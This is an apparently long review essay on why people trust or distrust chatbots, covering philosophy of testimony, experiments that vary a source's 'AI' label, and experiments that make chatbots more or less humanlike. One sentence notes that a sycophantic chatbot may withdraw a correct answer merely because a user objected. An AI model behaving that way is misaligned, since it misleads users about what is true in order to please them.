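Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, defends the more radical view that chatbot outputs have no literal meaning. On widely accepted theories, words have meaning because speakers intend something by them or follow shared conventions, and chatbots do neither. This seems to imply that anyone who finds meaning in their answers is deluded, as Joseph Weizenbaum concluded when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to ELIZA, his 1960s imitation of a psychotherapist. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was playing make-believe, like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. Some users sincerely believe they are talking to a person, and Mallory agrees that they are mistaken.

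Make-believe can also produce knowledge. We treat the marks on a pocket calculator as answers to our questions, although the calculator doesn't understand numbers. We can learn from these marks because they reliably match the results of correct arithmetic. People can play a similar game with a Ouija board, but they learn nothing from it because its messages don't reliably match the facts. If Mallory is right, the parent can learn a fact about sunscreen from the game as long as the underlying model is reliable on such facts. But the character's kindness is part of the fiction, and gives the parent no reason to think that anyone outside the fiction cares about the baby.

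A chatbot is connected to real speakers because its training text includes a great deal of human testimony. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model inherits what people have testified but not their standing as testifiers. It also predicts that training preserves general patterns of language more consistently than it preserves who made a claim or what evidence counts against it. A chatbot might therefore write like a dermatologist without retaining which dermatologist made a claim or that the FDA has since changed its rules.

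Bell recommends keeping the ordinary concept of testimony and reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, wherever the two are alike in the relevant ways. Suppose the parent gets conflicting answers from two chatbots. With human experts, we would compare their past accuracy, look for bias and see whether other experts agree. These checks help us judge whether an expert is likely to be right, so they should help with chatbots too. AI systems can have a track record in the same sense that people do, but Bell lists sincerity among the human properties with no counterpart in AI. The method therefore helps the parent judge a chatbot's competence, but it cannot show that a chatbot is sincere.

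### Is either attitude a mistake?

Petruzella argues that people already treat chatbots as informants in ordinary conversation, since they argue with chatbots and accept "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction. If the practice is genuine, Petruzella says, it brings commitments, including a duty to evaluate what chatbots say about their own inner states instead of dismissing it out of hand. If the practice is only pretence, we should ask why we keep it up. Mallory's calculator example suggests one reason: pretence can be a convenient way to get information.

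Treating a chatbot as an informant also cannot give its words the support that an informant's words would have. When a pharmacist withdraws advice, the admission carries weight partly because it is embarrassing. A sycophantic chatbot, however, may withdraw a correct answer just because the parent objected. The parent's attitude therefore explains how the belief came about, but does not show whether anything supports it.

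One way to test a person's reason for believing an AI is to ask whether it would still hold after a reminder that the source is a machine. Elizabeth Fricker accepts that travellers who discover that a station announcement is automated still have good reason to believe it. A parent who believes a chatbot because its earlier answers turned out to be right would also still have good reason, but one who believes it because "it cares about my baby" would need a new reason.

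Reliabilists might say that neither parent is making a mistake if the chatbot is nearly always right about sunscreen. Vallor and Wu (2020) suggest in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that most people implicitly take this view of machine learning. But it is hard to decide which process has to be reliable. The same act could be described as "believing this chatbot about sunscreen", which may usually lead to the truth, or as "believing whoever sounds kind" or "believing machines", which may not. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. The parent's attitude matters most when circumstances change, because it affects which warning signs they look for. A parent who trusts the chatbot because it sounds kind has no particular reason to wonder whether its information is out of date.

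### What would justify each kind of trust

To trust a chatbot as an instrument, the parent needs evidence that it works. Iizuka draws on Ernest Sosa's account, in which an instrument must be reliable in the situation and the user must have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as repeated success or a recommendation. A record of success should cover similar questions and the same version of the chatbot, since companies keep replacing their models. ChatGPT's nine accurate answers about sun protection in May 2025 are weak evidence of how a later model handles an ingredient approved in June 2026. Few parents could compile a better record themselves, so even those who treat the chatbot as an instrument would usually have to rely on the testimony of people who had tested it.

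To trust a chatbot as they would a person, the parent needs reason to think that it is honest and that someone will answer for its mistakes. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, say that a trustworthy AI needs competence and virtues such as truthfulness and intellectual humility, and that it should explain its evidence and state what would prove it wrong. They argue that a system which reliably behaves in these ways serves the same purpose as a virtuous person, whatever its internal states. But if honesty is just reliable behaviour, the parent again needs a track record, this time of the chatbot admitting ignorance and giving unwelcome answers, such as telling a hopeful parent that the FDA's finding does not cover a four-month-old.

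Freiman instead looks for responsibility and goodwill in the people and institutions behind the system. We trust a bridge in this way when we trust the people who built and maintain it. It is harder to tell who is responsible for a chatbot's answer because so many people contribute to it, which is known as the problem of "many hands". Marchal and colleagues point out that human experts also get some of their credibility from institutions, such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty. A company could offer something comparable by accepting liability for bad advice and disclosing any payments from sunscreen manufacturers. This would give the parent a reason to trust the company, which a sympathetic tone cannot do.

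## Experiments that change only the source label

The most direct way to test the machine heuristic is to give everyone the same text and change only the stated author. Graefe, Haim and colleagues (2016), in *Readers' perception of computer-generated news*, varied the stated author and the real one independently. They asked 986 people to rate two news articles, one on sport and one on finance. A reader might see a match report written by software presented as a journalist's, or the reverse. People always gave slightly better ratings to articles declared human-written, whoever had really written them.

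Such a difference could come from either label. If parents believe the sunscreen answer more when a doctor seems to have written it, the word "AI" may have put them off, or the word "doctor" may have reassured them. A third group that sees no label can help separate these explanations. Kapadia and colleagues included one in their study of financial advice, but most experiments on this question compare only a machine label with a human one.

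### Giving a machine personal information

Sundar and Jinyoung Kim published the credit card experiment in 2019, in a paper also called *Machine heuristic*. They asked 160 people to book a flight through a chat agent, which was either a machine or a human. Once the agent found a flight, it asked for a credit card number. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, participants then reported whether they intended to provide it, so the experiment measured intention rather than actual disclosure.

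People were more willing to give their number to the machine than to the human agent, but this depended on how strongly they already believed that machines are secure and trustworthy. Sundar and Kim measured this belief with five statements. Strong believers were more willing than weak believers to give the machine their number, but the two groups did not differ when the agent was human. Among weak believers, the type of agent made no difference.

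This is better evidence for the machine heuristic than a correlation between liking machines and trusting them. If the five statements had only identified people who trust easily, as the scale used by Jung and colleagues may have done, high scorers should also have been more willing to trust the human agent. High scorers may still have differed in other ways, such as how often they shopped online.

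Sundar suggests that people trust machines with such details because machines don't gossip or plan to steal, but he warns that the people who run the machines might. *Sharing information with AI (versus a human) impairs brand trust* (Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli, 2024) reports two pilot studies and nine experiments with 2,887 people. Participants trusted a company less after giving information to its AI than after giving it to a human employee. They seem to have shared Sundar's worry about the people who run the machines.

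In one experiment, 301 people imagined giving their contact details to a new company's customer representative. Their trust in the company averaged 4.54 when the representative was human and 4.04 when it was an AI. They also expected the AI to share the details with more people. Lefkeli and colleagues argue that customers don't see the AI itself as receiving the details, so they think about the people behind it.

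The researchers then traced the drop in trust through two intermediate steps. The AI label raised the expected audience by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of expected audience went with a 0.72-point stronger feeling that the representative would exploit the information, and each extra point of that feeling went with 0.38 points less trust. The effect through both steps is therefore 0.58 × 0.72 × −0.38, or about −0.16, roughly a third of the total drop.

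A chain of ratings like this doesn't prove that one step caused the next, but Lefkeli and colleagues also changed some of the steps directly. When they told participants that the company would encrypt the call and not share its details, the gap in trust between human and AI fell from 0.89 to 0.43 points, although the statistical evidence for the drop was borderline. In another experiment, people normally trusted a dating app more if a human expert matched its users than if an algorithm did. The difference disappeared among participants who had first recalled feeling exploited by a company, because they trusted the human version less. It also disappeared when a picture made the algorithm look humanlike.

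Most of these customers were hypothetical, except in a small test that used Google advertisements for an invented financial adviser. "Talk to our people" drew clicks 1.97 percent of the time and "Talk to our AI" 0.88 percent. The two advertisements received only 31 clicks between them, so a few more on the AI version would have made the difference statistically insignificant.

The findings of the credit card and brand experiments can both be right, because Sundar and Kim asked whether people would hand over information, while Lefkeli and colleagues asked what people thought of the company after they had done so. Someone may prefer typing a card number into a machine because no clerk will see it, and still wonder where the company will send it. People may therefore believe that the program is secure without believing the same of its owner.

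### Believing what a machine has written

News was one of the first subjects with enough label experiments to combine their results. *Automated Journalism* (Graefe and Bohlken, 2020) is a meta-analysis that pools 12 experiments with 4,473 readers in total. It reports each result as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

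Overall, readers found human-written and automated news equally credible (d = 0), but this average combined studies with different designs. When researchers gave readers the same text under different labels, the human label raised credibility (d = 0.5). When they removed the labels and varied the text, credibility did not differ. When they labeled articles with their true source, readers found the automated ones more credible. This last result is weak evidence about the effect of labels, because the automated articles in those studies may have been better.

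Graefe and Bohlken conclude that the label results contradict the machine heuristic. Readers seem to value journalists' expertise, or the sense of hearing from a person, more than a computer's lack of ideology. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. The studies with true labels gave a d of 5.1 for readability, but most of the 12 experiments used five-point scales, on which a gap that large would require people who read the same version to agree almost perfectly.

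A larger meta-analysis, Wang and Huang's (2024) *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, found a more modest effect. Across 30 experiments, naming a machine as the author slightly reduced credibility. It had no overall effect on how readers evaluated the news, but it lowered their evaluations of social and political stories compared with environmental ones. This is hard to reconcile with the machine heuristic, because readers have most reason to worry about an author's ideology in political news, so an impartial machine should have its greatest advantage there. Perhaps readers think political reporting requires judgement, in which case the negative machine heuristic would count against a computer.

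Much of the software in the earlier news experiments filled in prewritten sentences with sports results or share prices. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) is a closer test of how people judge a present-day chatbot. In July 2025, 1,502 US adults saw fictional conversations in which someone asked for health advice. The adviser was a registered nurse called Nurse Dobson, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's at 3.21. They were also more inclined to think the patient should follow the human nurse's advice.

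The content of the advice mattered about as much as the label. Some participants read advice that fitted common expectations, such as going to hospital with chest discomfort. Others read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux when a heart attack was unlikely. The expected advice scored 3.46 and the surprising advice 3.12, with a wider gap for chest discomfort than for a question about diet. The gap was similar for all three advisers, so the AI label gave people no special confidence in advice that went against their intuition.

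Landrum and colleagues also tested the claim that people think machines are less biased. They wrote neutral, conservative and liberal versions of advice about freezing one's eggs, and predicted that participants would see less political bias when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI. The label made no difference. But the typical participant saw no political bias in any version, so an AI label could hardly have reduced it. A more obviously slanted text would have been a fairer test.

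Participants considered the human nurse more competent and more benevolent than either AI, although all three scored above the midpoint on both measures. People who were more sceptical of medicine, agreeing with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do", thought the AI nurse more competent. This resembles Molina and Sundar's finding that people who distrust other humans trust AI more. If sceptics had a general faith in machines, they should also have rated ChatGPT higher, but scepticism was not linked to higher ratings for it. The researchers had not predicted the pattern, and the correlation between scepticism and the AI nurse's perceived competence was only 0.18.

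### Compared with which human?

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose its forecasts over a human's, even though the algorithm was more accurate on average. They called this algorithm aversion, a phrase other researchers began to use for a general dislike of advice from machines. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that people in the control groups of the original experiments chose the algorithm more often than their own judgement or another person's, so the experiments did not show a general dislike.

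Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then told all of them that the answer might be 163 pounds. Some participants read that this was the average guess of people in an earlier study, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm. The weight of advice was 0.30 when the number was attributed to people and 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm. The stranger actually weighed 164 pounds, so both groups would have done better to follow the advice more closely.

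Logg and colleagues called this algorithm appreciation, and found it again when people predicted how popular songs would be and how attractive one person would find another. They also asked other researchers to forecast the attraction result, and those researchers expected the opposite. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

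The humans in these experiments were ordinary participants, not experts. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, noticed that this was typical of studies that found appreciation, whereas studies that found aversion usually compared the machine with a doctor or another qualified person. Their examples include:

| Human source | Machine source | Source people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| "A very well qualified person" | "An algorithm" | Human |
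| A physician | A computer program | Human |
| A financial expert who makes good predictions | A statistical model that makes good predictions | Human |
| Participants in an earlier experiment | An algorithm | Machine |
| Dr. Jones, with a 75 percent success rate | HealthComp, with a 95 percent success rate | Machine |

Such studies also differ in their tasks, so Hou and Jung ran two nearly identical decision experiments, changing only the descriptions of the human and the algorithm. People followed the algorithm more with one pair of descriptions and the human more with the other. The descriptions seemed to affect people's choices by changing how competent each source appeared. These results suggest that there is no single answer to whether people trust machines more than humans, because researchers can reverse the result by changing how they describe the two.

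This also limits what the nurse study implies for the parent with the sunscreen. A chatbot may seem less credible than a registered nurse but more credible than a stranger on a parenting forum. Readers of a persuasive message may doubt a partisan campaigner's honesty more than their knowledge, so an impartial machine could have an advantage even if it seemed no more competent.

### When the label helps

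Competence may not be enough if people also want someone to consider their individual case. Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They predicted that people would prefer AI only when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not seem to need personal treatment. People preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and preferred humans otherwise (d = 0.50).

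MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and sorting large datasets. They resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, where they want someone to recognise what is unusual about them. An AI label might therefore increase a parent's trust in an answer about the permitted concentration of bemotrizinol, which is the same for everyone. It would probably reduce trust in an answer about whether the cream had caused this baby's rash, even if the parent thought the AI knew more than a doctor.

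The two conditions describe an average tendency, and individual studies vary widely. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives an 80 percent prediction interval, the range in which four out of five new studies should fall. Where both conditions held, the interval ran from −0.14 to 0.67 after outliers were removed, so a new study could still find a slight preference for humans. The researchers also sorted tasks by how much logic or emotion they involved, but none of these classifications predicted when people would prefer AI. This counts against the idea that people want machines for logic and humans for feelings.

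According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated the AI's capability and the need for personal treatment in each context, and the original participants may have judged both differently. The studies listed in the supplement also date from 2022 or earlier, so they cover reactions to hiring software, robots and investment programs, but not to chatbots like today's. People who have since used a capable chatbot may place many tasks in a different category.

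Two other meta-analyses suggest that reluctance is small and shrinking. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found an average preference for humans of 0.21 across 440 effects, falling close to zero in the most recent years. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) found a preference of 0.15 across 287 effects and a similar trend. In this second analysis, people accepted AI more readily when it seemed more capable than humans and when it gave advice instead of acting by itself. They accepted it less for moral decisions and for tasks involving private information, which resemble the brand experiments more than the credit card one.

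These reviews disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable towards physical robots than towards algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found that robots provoked the most negative responses. The disagreement matters little for chatbots, but it shows how much such averages depend on which studies researchers include. Qin's and Li's teams both found that people are more favourable to AI in what they say than in what they do, so a questionnaire may overstate how much an AI label would help in practice.

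Together, the results suggest that an AI label helps when the alternative is a layperson and the question has the same answer for everyone, but hurts when the alternative is a trusted expert or when people want individual attention. In news and health, where the usual comparison is with a professional, the effect is mostly negative but small.

### A label without a conversation

Few participants in these experiments used the system they were judging. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, quotes Landrum on the nurse study: "People did not actually interact with any AI tools." They read someone else's conversation about someone else's health. Of the 287 effects that Li and colleagues analysed, only seven came from real-world settings. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic studies, so laboratory experiments may overstate the influence of a label.

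One reason could be that experiments make people pay attention to the source label. Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who could not name the source of the advice, so everyone in their results had noticed the label. A parent who has chatted with the same program for months may hardly think about what it is. By then the parent also has other evidence, such as whether the program's earlier answers were right and how it responds to follow-up questions.

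The lack of conversation matters even more for the rival theory, Computers Are Social Actors, because a line of text above an article doesn't behave socially. Readers who prefer a human author in such an experiment are choosing between two descriptions, so their preference cannot show that they would hold back from a chatbot that asked about their baby and remembered the answer.

*Human or Not?* (Huang-Isherwood, Cho and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this. In the study, 126 people spent 30 minutes messaging a partner about either politics or casual subjects. The partner was always a trained human assistant, but some participants believed it was a bot. Those who thought their partner was human reported a better relationship and more interest in politics. The supposed bots wrote like people, so the label should have made little difference if only social behaviour mattered.

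Huang-Isherwood and colleagues interpret this as support for machine heuristics, though it fits the negative machine heuristic better than the positive one. The evidence is also limited because each of the four groups (two labels by two topics) had only about 30 people and, unlike a printed article, half an hour of free conversation differs from person to person. The main results concern the relationship and interest in politics, so they don't show whether participants were less likely to believe what a "bot" told them.

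## Experiments that make the chatbot more or less humanlike

To test whether people trust chatbots as they would trust other people, researchers have to let participants chat with a program and vary how humanlike it is. Early results favoured humanlike design. *The Influence of AI-Based Chatbots and Their Design on Users' Trust*, a 2021 experiment on online loan applications with only 160 participants, found that a conversational interface and humanlike features each raised trust in both the interface and the lender. Both changes seemed to work by increasing social presence, the feeling of being with someone who responds.

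Language models have since made fluent conversation standard, so the question now is whether a name, a warm tone or a voice makes people trust a chatbot any more.

### What makes a chatbot seem human

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which 3,500 people chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own languages. In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries spent about four minutes discussing everyday subjects such as food. They knew they were talking to a program, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim a body or emotions. Even so, 68 percent rated it as humanlike and 75 percent as conscious.

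The researchers also asked participants to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. The most common answer was the flow of the conversation, which 32.1 percent mentioned. Another 24.4 percent mentioned how well the chatbot understood their perspective, and 22.5 percent its response speed. Fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul.

These percentages include complaints as well as praise, so some people who mentioned speed may have found the chatbot too fast to be human. They are also approximate, because an AI model sorted the answers and its labels only moderately matched those of human coders. But no plausible sorting error would explain the gap between 75 percent and 0.5 percent. Many people will call a chatbot conscious if asked, but hardly anyone brings it up unprompted. This fits the Computers Are Social Actors account, which does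 not require people to believe that the machine has a mind.

On a five-point scale, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot's humanlikeness at 3.98 on average, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Across all ten countries, 76 percent said they would prefer a more humanlike system.

### A game that measures trust

For the second study, the researchers created four versions of the chatbot by varying its design and its manner. The humanlike design had a human emoji, a local equivalent of the name Alex, informal wording, and replies that varied in speed and length. The machine-like design had a robot emoji and gave prompt, neutral replies. The chatbot's manner was either sociable, with warmth, empathy and follow-up questions, or factual and focused on the task. Each of 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan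 and the United States used one version.

People rated the version with both humanlike design and a sociable manner 0.386 points higher for humanlikeness than the version with neither. Humanlike design alone added 0.204 points and a sociable manner alone added 0.181, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two. People also sent more messages to the most humanlike version (d = 0.25), perhaps partly because its follow-up questions prompted replies.

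To measure trust, the researchers adapted a game that economists introduced in 1995. Each participant received 100 points, which they could exchange for money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that number, and the chatbot then decided how many points to return:

participant's final points = 100 − points sent + points returned

Suppose a participant sends 60 points, so the chatbot receives 180. If the chatbot returns half, the participant finishes with 40 + 90 = 130 points, but if it keeps everything, the participant has only 40. Participants therefore gain from sending points only if the chatbot returns more than they sent.

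Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (d = 0.002). A small study can miss a real difference, so the researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect of a given size. The tests ruled out an effect of 0.2 or more, but not a smaller one. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly overall either.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because the humanlike features did not make the chatbot seem more intelligent, more competent or closer to the user's goals. The game may also have been a poor test of the kind of trust that matters for advice. Participants knew that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, so they had good reason to expect little back from it, however friendly it had been. They could still have believed its advice about something like sunscreen. The questionnaire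 included a question about whether the chatbot's information was correct, but a chat about food gave participants little to doubt.

### Brazil and Japan

The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike features made people more eager to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a potential friend, and raised the trust they reported in a questionnaire. In Japan, all three measures fell among people who used the version with a humanlike design but a factual manner.

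Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people in Japan are more familiar with humanlike machines, so they expect more of them and notice when they seem inauthentic. The combination may instead have put people off, since a chatbot with a first name and emojis might seem cold if it shows no interest in the user.

These results may also be due to chance. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. That makes 108 comparisons, about five of which would look significant by chance even if humanlike features had no effect anywhere. The researchers call these results exploratory. The most humanlike version scored significantly higher for humanlikeness than the plainest one in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. However, the researchers write in their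 abstract that humanlike design reliably increased anthropomorphism in every country.

The researchers also acknowledge that they tested one model, through text, on everyday topics, and measured only immediate reactions. Medical or financial advice might produce different results. They planned their analysis for the second study in advance but did not formally register the plan because of an upload problem. Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells its own chatbots.

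### Investment advice

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) studied a subject with higher stakes. They had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot came in eight versions, which combined a name ("David" or "bot#156"), an image (a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer) and a style (friendly or procedural).

The friendly style raised perceived humanlikeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph added 0.20 points, while the name made almost no difference (0.01). None of the three features had a detectable effect on cognitive or affective trust, which is consistent with the trust game's result.

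However, people who found the chatbot more humanlike, whichever version they had used, also trusted it more. Reani and colleagues examined how this perception related to the risk that people saw in the recommended investment. Their regression results imply the following changes for each extra point of perceived humanlikeness:

| Path | Calculation | Change in perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Through cognitive trust | 0.218 × −0.359 | −0.08 |
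| Through affective trust | 0.401 × 0.105 | +0.04 |
| Not through either kind of trust | | +0.12 |
| Total | | +0.08 |

In their abstract, Reani and colleagues write that anthropomorphism indirectly reduces perceived risk by increasing both kinds of trust. Their results support this only for cognitive trust. Affective trust was associated with slightly higher perceived risk, and in an alternative analysis the association was not significant. Overall, people who found the chatbot more humanlike considered the investment slightly riskier. The researchers suggest that an emotional tone may sound like a sales pitch, or that a machine that seems almost human makes people uneasy.

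The pattern also depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. Each extra point of humanlikeness went with 0.09 points less perceived risk through cognitive trust among people who rated their knowledge as low, and 0.06 points less among those who rated it as high. The high group also showed a separate link in the opposite direction, with 0.16 points more perceived risk for each point of humanlikeness. If these links are causal, a humanlike adviser most reassures people who think they know little about finance, who are probably also the least able to check its advice.

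But these associations may not be causal, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a design, not to a perception. Humanlikeness could still affect trust, even though the study found no direct effect. The most humanlike version scored only 0.57 points higher for humanlikeness than the most machine-like one. Even if each point caused 0.40 points of affective trust, trust would differ by just 0.23 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation. With about 157 people per version, a comparison of the two would miss an effect that small more than half the time.

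### Warmth, empathy and competence

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, made much larger changes to a chatbot's behaviour. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence with 58 people, and of cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) with another 57. Each person had 18 interactions, making more than 2,000 in total, though the participants' average age was only about 21.

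This table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale changed when a quality went from minimal to maximal:

| Quality | Humanlikeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant change | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant change |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, without making the chatbot seem more human. Most of the gains came from going from minimal to medium levels. Going from medium to maximal warmth, for instance, had no significant effect on trust. This may help explain why extra sociability had so little effect with GPT-4o, which is already sociable by default.

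The qualities were also hard to separate. People rated the warmest chatbots 0.40 points more competent than the coldest ones, so warmth may have increased trust partly by making the chatbot seem more competent. The instruction to show cognitive empathy raised perceived competence by 0.80 points but perceived cognitive empathy by only 0.31, so its effect on trust may also have come from perceived competence.

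The subject of the conversation affected how humanlike people found the chatbot. In the warmth and competence group, people who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle rated its humanlikeness 4.09 on average, compared with 3.32 for those who discussed biology or history. Kadambi and colleagues found no significant difference between these subjects in trust or perceived competence.

These results suggest that if the parent's chatbot replied that it was worried about the baby too, it would seem more human but no more trustworthy. Some expressions of closeness may even reduce trust. In *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of companion-like behaviour, chatbots that made claims about their relationship with the user scored lower on likability, humanlikeness and both kinds of trust. People also liked a chatbot less, and had less cognitive trust in it, when it mentioned that it was an AI.

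### Voice and the word "I"

Speech has had a clearer effect than most other cues. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) showed 2,165 people answers from an imitation language model. Some only read the answers, while others also heard them. The model referred to itself as either "I" or "the system". Speech made the model seem more humanlike.

Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, used the same cues with 1,530 US adults aged 18 to 78. According to Google Research's summary, adding speech consistently made the system seem more humanlike and more accurate, regardless of the listener's generation. This humanlike cue therefore increased belief even though reading an answer aloud adds no evidence that it is true.

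The word "I" had no general effect in the 2026 experiment, but *Humanizing Machines*, a 2025 review, cites research in which "I" and emotional language made a system's answers seem more credible and less risky. The review also cites studies in which humanlike cues raised expectations, so that a single failure caused more anger and less satisfaction. These studies go against the prediction that people will forgive a humanlike chatbot's mistakes as they would a person's.

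An older field experiment tested the effects of the machine's voice and the user's voice separately. In *Trusting in Machines*, Schroeder and Schroeder (2018) recruited 304 people on a street corner outside a Californian university. Participants talked or typed to Cleverbot, an entertainment chatbot, which talked or typed back. They then ticked which of 12 items they would let it have, such as their location, email or credit card number. People who had talked ticked 6.45 items on average, compared with 5.53 for people who had typed. It made no difference whether Cleverbot talked or typed, and its voice did not make it seem more human.

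Schroeder and Schroeder propose that talking makes people rely more on intuition and exercise less self-control. If so, talking can lead people to disclose more without changing their opinion of the machine, and participants did not report trusting Cleverbot more when they talked to it. The researchers also suggest that Cleverbot's voice may not have sounded human enough, which could explain why their results differ from those of the later experiments. However, the later experiments also measured a different outcome, the perceived accuracy of information.

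MSI's *How to Communicate With AI Agents*, a summary of marketing research, reports that people prefer to share information with a human by voice but with an AI by text, which they consider more authentic for a machine. People could prefer typing to an AI and still reveal more when they talk to it.

### Tool, machine or companion

Companies and journalists can also make a system seem more human by how they describe it. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between pairs of invented AI products, such as two shopping assistants. One description in each pair used humanlike words, such as "know" or "decide", and the other avoided them. When people chose a product to trust for their own use, they picked the one with the humanlike description 51 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from chance.

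The type of product mattered more than the wording. People preferred humanlike descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants. In a second round, Inie and colleagues moved each kind of humanlike language to different products, and the preference mostly stayed with the original products. Many people explained their choice by what could go wrong. One wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people." Since everyone had to choose one of the two products, some may have trusted neither.

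*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of language models in general. Most of the 470 participants watched a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, while the rest saw no video. The companion video strengthened people's belief that the models had mental capacities such as intentions or memory. That belief averaged 2.76 on a seven-point scale after the companion video, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. But the companion video did not increase trust in what the models write, which averaged 4.31 after that video and 4.77 after the tool video, with the other two groups in between.

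This difference may exist because the tool video described tasks that language models are good at, which is a direct reason to trust them. That explanation is simpler than the machine heuristic, which could explain the difference if the word "tool" makes people think of an impartial instrument. But then the machine video should have worked at least as well, and it did not.

Nine months later, the researchers showed the same videos to new participants and tested their behaviour. The 604 participants answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of an invented model called Theta. The researchers made half of Theta's answers wrong and, independently, half of them self-contradictory. One answer, for example, stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned.

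The videos did not significantly change how often people chose Theta's answer, which was about 75 percent of the time in every group. But when Theta contradicted itself, people who had seen the machine video chose its answer only 57 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for all participants. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may keep people vigilant, which is almost the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts. The machine video explained how language models generate text, so it may have replaced a vague belief that machines are accurate with a more realistic one.

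### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they compare. People who find a chatbot more humanlike usually trust it more than other users of the same chatbot do, but randomly assigning people to a more humanlike design often barely changes their trust. In the Cleverbot experiment, people who found the chatbot more humanlike were willing to share more with it (r = 0.19). But once Schroeder and Schroeder controlled for how comfortable people were with technology and how much they trusted Cleverbot in general, the positive link disappeared and even turned slightly negative. A general liking for technology could produce the same pattern in the investment study.

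The experiments also differ in how much they changed perceived humanlikeness. Schimmelpfennig's and Reani's teams each raised it by about a tenth of the length of the scale. Kadambi and colleagues raised it by more than a fifth when they varied warmth, and they did find an effect on trust. But each of their participants used nine versions of the chatbot in turn, which makes differences in warmth easier to notice than they would be for a parent who uses only one chatbot.

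Higher stakes are a less convincing explanation so far. Reani and colleagues chose a serious subject, but their participants only rated the risk of an investment, without having to invest. The trust game involved real money, but it followed a chat about trivial subjects. Changing the chatbot's design had no detectable effect on trust in either experiment. A parent deciding what to put on a baby's skin has more to lose than anyone in these experiments. That parent might pay more attention to whether the chatbot seems competent, or be more grateful for a kind reply.

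Culture could matter too, but most of the evidence comes from the United States, as did more than 90 percent of the participants in the investment study. Differences in language could change the effect of a cue even if people everywhere wanted the same things from a chatbot. According to *Humanizing Machines*, Americans hear "maybe" as a polite softener, whereas Koreans hear it as evasive. A chatbot that tells the parent "maybe wait until six months" could therefore seem considerate in the United States and unreliable in Korea.

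## Experiments that vary both cues

Most label experiments test how people react to the word "AI", and most chat experiments test how they react to a name, a face or a warm tone. Few measure whether one cue weakens the effect of the other. If people see a kind chatbot as less impartial, a designer who adds warmth may gain one kind of trust and lose another. To test this, researchers have to vary both cues and ask the same people how kind and how impartial the chatbot seems.

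In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) varied both cues in two experiments with German adults, and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. People read about an AI in one experiment and chatted with an AI in the other. Both questionnaires measured the machine heuristic and social presence, so the researchers could test whether either belief explained each cue's effect.

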